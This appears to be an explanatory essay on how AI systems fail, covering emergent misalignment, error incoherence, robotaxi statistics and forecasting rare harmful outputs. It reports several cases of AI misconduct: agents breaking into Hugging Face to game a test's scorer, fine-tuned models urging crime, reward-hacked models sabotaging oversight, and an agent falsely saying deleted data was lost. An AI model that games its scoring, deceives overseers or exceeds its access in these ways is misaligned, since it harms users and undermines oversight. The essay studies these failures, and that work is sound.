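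The first answer was fluent, so a user who didn't know the name would have had little reason to doubt it. When Tang and colleagues tested five models on text containing sampled glitch tokens, the models copied the text without error only 39.5 percent of the time and completed names in program code correctly 52.6 percent of the time. An agent with the same fault could miscopy a file name and change the wrong file. Such strings are rare in ordinary text, however, which is why the models never learned them.

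The evidence is thinner for commercial models, whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the suspect strings, while none of the strings they had found for Claude 2 seemed to trip up Claude 3. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but their cited sources are a user's bug report and a forum post, respectively.

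Hruss's post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) reports that a message consisting of "see the below" and a dash led Opus 5 to write text that looked as if it came from another user's prompt. Hruss thinks the model treated the message as unfinished and completed it. Language models learn to continue text before they learn to answer questions, so an odd message could plausibly bring the earlier behaviour back. Austin's Nerdy Things sent the model punctuation 649 times to study a similar effect (*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, 2026). Hyphens and dashes are among the most common tokens, so the effect can't be caused by rare tokens. When Hruss asked the model why it had written the text, it consistently answered that the text had been in the prompt, which is another reason to distrust the Replit agent's confession.

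### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

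Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted responses that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the models trained on wrong answers gave such responses. Asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

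A lack of safety training doesn't explain the result. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7 percent of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the normal version.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows how to imitate. Fine-tuning examples of bad car advice fit both a model that is wrong only about cars and a character who gives harmful advice about everything, just as pictures of cows on grass fit both a rule based on the cow's shape and one based on the grass. If the model has already learned the character from stories and arguments on the web, strengthening that character may be an easier change than learning thousands of separate errors about brakes and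 oil.

Wang and colleagues tested this by looking inside GPT-4o. For each token, a network's middle layer produces a long list of numbers. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these lists as combinations of a few directions chosen from 2.1 million, many of which match something a person can name. From the directions that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, they selected ten. The most influential was active in text from what they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the numbers inside the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from those inside the fine-tuned models made such answers much rarer. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the direction affects the behaviour.

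Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for each answer rather than from written examples, produced the same effect in o3-mini, another OpenAI model. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a whole character from it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models, including some related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened a single direction, models that had previously behaved well gave misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

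The broad effect is uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This fits the idea that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one, though a few failed attempts can't rule out a schedule that works.

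It's less clear how often this would happen by accident. Researchers produced almost all the harmful data in these experiments by asking language models for bad answers. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same stories did. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

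The damage is also easy to undo once someone notices it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But a company that fine-tunes a model on car advice will mostly test it on questions about cars, and those tests won't reveal that its answers about robbing banks have changed.

### How much of the error is random

A model that has changed its character should err in the same direction again and again. Other failures change from one attempt to the next, because the program picks each token partly at random and one different token early on can lead to a different plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

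error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how far individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistakes, to 1, when its mistakes vary but its average result is right.

Suppose two coding agents attempt the same task many times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Both agents pass half the tests on average. The first always fails the same five, so its results never vary and its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in a random half of its attempts. Its average on every test is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the target, so the squared bias is 0.25. The variance is also 0.25. The two add up to a total error of 0.5, and variance makes up half of it, so the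 error-incoherence is 50 percent.

A high error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is erratic. If a third agent passes each test 90 percent of the time, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90 percent. It is still the best of the three agents.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a logarithmic version of the split between bias and variance. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were longer or shorter than the median. Errors in the longer attempts were clearly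 more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. One likely reason is that small random differences accumulate over a series of steps unless something corrects them, but the researchers did not test this.

When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt therefore seems to be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it.

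The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all groups of questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest ones, bias fell faster than variance, so the errors became more incoherent, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they had learned the goal sooner than how to reach it reliably.

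Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. An agent can average its answers to a quiz, but it can't average repeated deletions of a database, because the first deletion removes the data. It could still retry actions that are easier to reverse.

All these models date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent will fail on an open-ended job.

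### Senseless and purposeful failures

Hägele and colleagues expect variance to make up more of advanced systems' error on hard tasks, so that their failures look more like industrial accidents than scheming. But variance doesn't measure how senseless an error is. Inception-v3 mistook the patterned turtle for a rifle quite consistently, though it wasn't pursuing a goal. Thirty attempts at a programming task may contain thirty different mistakes, each of which a competent programmer could have made.

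In a purposeful failure, the agent's steps serve one aim, and the agent looks for another route when its first is blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. Christiano would count this as a malign failure because the agents worked competently towards an aim nobody wanted.

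The case doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' measurements, which exclude tasks where the training objective differs from what the engineers want. The researchers warn that bias could come to dominate in such tasks as models improve. An agent that works for a high score when its engineers want the task solved fits this description, and more capability would make it better at getting the score.

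Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. The models' answers aren't senseless, because they are consistent with one another, as if one malicious character had given them. But Wang and colleagues used 44 questions that each required only a single reply, and recommending a bank robbery doesn't show that a model would pursue a goal over a hundred steps.

It is unclear from public accounts which kind of failure the Replit incident was. A single careless command would explain the deletion. The false claim that the data were lost looks like concealment, but the model could also have made it because it had no information about the rollback feature.

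## Whether people can predict these failures

A failure does less harm if someone predicts it, whether it is senseless or purposeful. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an opinion piece by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that the ways AI can fail are extremely hard to predict. In one of its examples, a driverless car from Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Many experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

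People who say that no human would predict such a failure may mean that a human wouldn't make the same error, that a human couldn't guess the error even after seeing the input, or that nobody could have predicted which inputs would cause errors. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a teacher may know which sums a pupil will get wrong without making those mistakes herself.

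### Whether people and networks make the same errors

Two observers who each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly will agree on most of them, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, the agreement that remains after subtracting what accuracy alone would produce. They first count the fraction of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, c_obs. If the observers have accuracies p_1 and p_2 and err independently, the expected fraction is

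c_exp = p_1p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

Error consistency is the observed excess over this, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The result, called kappa, is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose a person and a network each get 90 of 100 pictures right. Then c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If both are wrong on the same 4 pictures, both are right on 84, so c_obs is 0.88 and kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. If both are wrong on only one of the same pictures, c_obs is 0.82, which equals c_exp, so kappa is 0.

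Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard convolutional networks with ten people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. In the largest test, 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person and 0.080 between the older AlexNet and a person. At the accuracies in the example above, two people would share about four errors in ten, while a person and ResNet-50 would share between one and two in ten.

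The networks were much more consistent with one another. Kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, which would mean more than seven shared errors in ten. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet didn't make errors more like people's on the mixed pictures or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes. All these pictures were deliberately odd. On ordinary photographs, both people and networks were right about 96 percent of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

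Kappa also ignores which wrong answer was given. If a person calls a blurred bus a lorry and a network calls it an ostrich, kappa counts that as agreement because both got the picture wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured both kappa and how often two observers chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. They used pictures with 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, grouped these by how much they lowered people's accuracy, and set aside the ones that left people guessing.

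Two people were more consistent with each other than almost any model was with a person. But when the distortion was mild, several models chose the same wrong labels as people nearly as often as other people did. Xu and colleagues think a mild distortion can hide the right answer and suggest a particular wrong one to both people and models. Under strong blur or noise, the kappa between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

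CLIP and BLIP, which learned from pictures and text together, resembled people most consistently. Both are several years old, so the results provide little evidence about the multimodal models people use now. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) tested somewhat later models, including GPT-4V, on six tests of reading charts. Every model's pattern of errors was much less similar to people's patterns than those were to one another.

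*Purposeful Failure in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (Sinapayen, 2021) describes a network that is sensitive to the same visual illusions as people, so its claim that networks' mistakes "look nothing like" those of biological brains is too strong. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows that even adversarial changes have some effect on human vision, though the effect can be small. In an earlier experiment, people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percent when they saw altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds, while networks mislabelled the same kind of picture with high confidence.

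### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people could work out what a network had mistaken a picture for. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Over eight experiments with 1,800 people, they used several kinds of adversarial image, including Athalye and colleagues' 3D objects and the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had produced to fool AlexNet.

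Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often an average participant matched it.

| What participants did | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image: choose between the network's label and a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
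| Patterned image: choose between the network's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Patterned image: guess the network's label from a list of 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Patterned image: say what it shows, from the same 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of eight images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digit: guess which of the nine other digits the network saw | 11.1% | 16% | 89% |
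| Photograph with an altered patch: choose between two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 3D object with an altered surface: choose between two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who guesses blindly will match the network once on average, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would pass by this method. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

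But 10 percent is still almost five times the rate expected from blind guessing. For 63 percent of the images, the network's label was among the five that participants chose most often, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few images produced much of the agreement. One labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or curve that fitted the network's label but also several other labels. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

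To test whether people were guessing from such features, Dujmović and colleagues gave participants four labels for each of ten patterned images. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano". When the other three labels were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. When the other labels also suited the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement dropped to 28.5 percent.

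The researchers picked the competing labels by eye, so the low figure partly reflects their choice of tempting alternatives. But the network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including the tempting ones, and was more than 99 percent confident in its answer. The features that determined the network's answer only helped people narrow down the options.

People's agreement with the network depended as much on the choice of image as on the choice of labels. For the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues compared the patterned images that people had rated most and least like the object. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both. They also made new images of static and asked participants which of three matched a given label. Participants did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better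 than chance on any single image.

Zhou and Firestone suggested that people can usually see a resemblance between an altered image and the network's label for it when the alteration is visible and also fools other networks. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. Participants did well when the alternative labels were random, but did worse than chance when the alternatives suited the image. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could guess the network's label for the most famous adversarial example, a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after thousands of changes too small to see.

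In Zhou and Firestone's study, participants who said what an image showed matched the network as often as those who tried to guess its answer. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. People can say that the cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier has to give a label. Classifiers' answers therefore look strange partly because classifiers are forced to answer, and people give some of the same answers when an experimenter forces them to.

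How well people guess depends on the list they choose from, so no single percentage measures their ability. An engineer watching a classifier has no short list that includes the network's answer. The tests with 48 labels come closest to that situation, and people were wrong nine times in ten in those tests. They would probably do worse with 1,000 labels. The participants also knew that every picture had produced a surprising answer, whereas an engineer would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

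### Expecting a language model to fail

Users of a language model have to decide which questions to trust it with before they see its answers. They usually judge from earlier answers, as they would with a person. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this can make a more capable model make more errors in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, the second model gets a third wrong, while the first, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, makes no errors.

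Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. People were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

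People generalised in consistent ways, and Vafa and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict when people would change their estimates. They used BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs to score eight models. Let b be the believed probability of a correct answer and α a weight for how bad an error is. The score for a question is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. They averaged these scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. A user with α = 1 would rely on the model whenever its chance of being right seemed above 50 percent, and with α = 99 the threshold would be 99 percent.

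With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. With α = 99, it had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where errors do serious harm. But the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 is harder to predict.

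At α = 99, all eight models scored below 0.4, lower than the 0.5 that someone would get for any model and any α by always answering "50 percent." Nearly all the weight at that setting falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that the simulated people gave the model roughly a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly.

Some survey respondents who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a short sum, which it got wrong. Others saw it keep track of football players swapping positions, but it then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

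In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's sense of difficulty is a better guide. They gave 32 models additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. They used a survey to estimate how hard people would expect each question to be. In almost every case, models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, so people can roughly predict how a model's error rate will change with difficulty.

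People can't use a question's difficulty to find questions that are safe. With few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on the easier science questions, the models made errors even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on these. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, so it did little to make the easy ones safe. Wording could also matter, and a model might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed with "3913 + 92 =".

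Earlier models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle, which warned the user. Later models usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, and the participants often accepted wrong ones as correct. Their error rate was acceptably low only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

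Both of these studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use other software. Current models do both and probably make far fewer errors on short sums. But a medical-assessment study from July 2026, also titled *Beyond accuracy*, suggests that seeing a model succeed is still a poor reason to trust it. Twelve models each attempted the same task three times. Several made no errors on the runs they finished but failed completely on at least one run. The study didn't ask anyone to predict the results, but someone who had watched one perfect run would have had little reason to expect a failed one. When results vary this much between attempts, even an expert can't predict the result of a single attempt from the question alone.

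### How far the word "unpredictable" is right

Individual failures are much harder to predict than failure rates or kinds of failure. Ordinary users can tell that a language model will make more errors on harder questions, but there is fairly strong evidence up to 2023 that they can't tell which easy questions it will get wrong. Most participants in these surveys were not experts, and in Vafa's survey they saw only one answer before judging. Someone who has used the same model every day for months may do better, since Zhou and Firestone's participants improved with practice even on images of static.

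People and image classifiers mostly make different errors, at least for classifiers up to the generation of CLIP. People can still sometimes guess a classifier's error when the misleading pattern is visible, but they have no basis for a guess when the changes to the image are too small to see.

Experts can often predict a kind of failure once they know the mechanism. ALVINN's builders, for example, foresaw that it would drift. Go players learned to beat superhuman programs reliably, but only after a computer search had found the weakness. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise said its car crashed because the software estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. An engineer who had thought of articulated buses could have tested for this.

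Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, was harder to foresee. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and IEEE Spectrum still called the cause a mystery. Drivers now know that it can happen, but they don't know where it will.

For driving systems, the evidence comes from crashes reported in the news rather than from experiments, and it probably makes failures look less predictable than they are. Engineers can fix the failures they foresee before the car is on the road, so the reported crashes mostly come from failures they did not foresee.

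## Detecting failures before and during use

Engineers can find failures that nobody predicted by running a system many times before release and recording what goes wrong. After release, a runtime monitor can flag inputs or outputs that look unreliable. Rare failures are hard to detect with either method, because tests may never trigger them and a monitor has to distinguish them from a huge number of normal decisions.

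### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. After n flawless trials, engineers can rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, any p so high that a flawless record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The limit is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

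The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The equation therefore becomes −np = −3, or

p = 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, after 1,000 flawless trials engineers can be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 3 times in 1,000. They can't determine from those trials whether the true rate is zero or, say, 1 in 500.

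Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, which is 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. Manufacturers instead analyse and test the parts separately, which is hard to do with a single network trained end to end.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

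Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, an 80 percent chance of proving it would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require data on about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. Injuries are more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 percent improvement in those.

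### What the robotaxi mileage shows

When Kalra and Paddock published these figures, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own. The project later became Waymo, a robotaxi company, which reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The total was just over 220 million in March, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

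That total is close to the 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, but the two can't be compared directly. Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, whereas Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries into one category and claims 95 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers. At the current pace, driving the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate alone would take more than 40 years.

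The mileage is already large enough to compare injury rates. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 180 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. The random error in a count of 180 is about 15 percent either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

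The choice of human benchmark affects the comparison more than chance does. Kalra and Paddock's national figure works out to 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, a fifth of the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Waymo's local benchmark is probably fairer, because the national figure covers every kind of road and counts injured people rather than crashes, and many minor injuries go unreported. With human benchmarks this far apart, researchers have to match the roads and definitions carefully.

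Outside assessments are favourable but more cautious. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 percent fewer crashes, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), but the institute's president warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The article also cites other critics, who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

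The rule of three also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He warns that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from today's. Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

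A system can perform well on average and still repeat an error, as events in November 2026 showed. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents had led to a pause in freeway rides in May, and Waymo had changed its system before gradually resuming them from late July.

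This kind of error doesn't affect an injury rate until someone is hurt. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University makes a related complaint in Infobae that summary safety statistics can give too little weight to rare situations and minor incidents. The freeway incidents don't contradict the injury figures, but they show that millions of good miles on other roads are little evidence of how a system will handle construction closures.

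### Searching for failures

Most random tests put the system in situations that it handles well. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to predict where an agent would fail, so that they could concentrate their tests there.

They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, the agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell. The trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

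A network can't learn to predict failures that almost never appear in its data. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their failure predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which had failed far more often during training. The predictor learned to estimate the probability of failure in each episode from the starting situation, how far the agent's training had progressed and, where relevant, how much randomness the agent was using in its actions. The records already existed, so training the predictor required no extra test episodes.

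To find a failure, the researchers drew a batch of random starting situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. In the median case, they needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Finding one humanoid fall took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

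A search like this finds failures but doesn't show how common they are, because it picks hard cases. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests hard cases more often than they occur and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose 1 percent of tracks are hard, the agent crashes on 1 in 100 of those, and it never crashes on the others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests would probably show no crash. If engineers instead run half of the 1,000 tests on hard tracks, they should see about 5 crashes. Hard tracks are now 50 times as common as they should be, so each crash counts as 1/50:

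estimated failure rate = (5 × 1/50) / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the right answer, from tests that would usually have found nothing.

The most efficient approach is to oversample each situation in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. A track with a predicted failure probability of 4 percent is oversampled twice as much as one with 1 percent. If the predictions are wrong, the estimate is still right on average, as long as every situation that could cause a failure has some chance of selection. But it may take many more episodes to converge.

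| Task | Random testing: episodes to find a failure | Directed search: episodes to find a failure | Random testing: episodes to estimate the rate | Importance sampling: episodes to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two columns of figures are medians for five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. Estimating saves less than searching because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

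The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If later training creates a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low probability and the tests may never reach it. Keeping a small chance of testing such cases doesn't help much. In the track example, a crash on an easy track would count 99 times as much as one on a hard track, so the estimate would be too low until such a crash happened and then jump. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

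They also drew all their starting situations from the distribution the agent was meant to handle. That makes sense for estimating a failure rate, but it excludes out-of-distribution inputs. The programs that beat KataGo, by contrast, could steer the game into positions that no ordinary opponent would produce.

Sagar and colleagues' program searches a limited range outside the original data, using reinforcement learning to find changes that make a model fail. For image classifiers, it chooses among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation, and its reward increases with the model's confidence in the wrong answer. It first tries scattered combinations, then explores a promising region in small steps. A person reviews the results, because some failures don't matter where the system will be used. For example, a car that can't recognise objects in snow may be acceptable in a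 tropical city. The program tests only the types of change its designers listed, so varying rotation and brightness would not reveal a failure that occurs only with an articulated bus.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

Because a language model's answers vary, a request that got a harmless answer in testing may get a harmful one later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If users send 100,000 queries and each has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

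1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would produce no harmful answers 99 times out of 100. But if engineers measure each query's elicitation probability, they get information even from queries that have never produced a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

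−log Q(n) = A × n^(−c)

Here A and c are positive constants, which they estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of 10^−1.69, or about 2 percent, even though no query in the test of 1,000 had a probability above 0.1 percent.

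The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the smallest of which was 100 queries, 72 percent were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so an error by a large factor could still be a small absolute difference.

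The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than using only the highest ones, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as medical assistant. They tried to forecast which prompts would lead the model to seek power or resist a shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently on an open-ended task.

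Most of the harmful-request experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because a model can calculate this in a single pass. This measure misses answers that give the same information in other words. Sampling whole answers can catch them but takes a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had to generate at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries.

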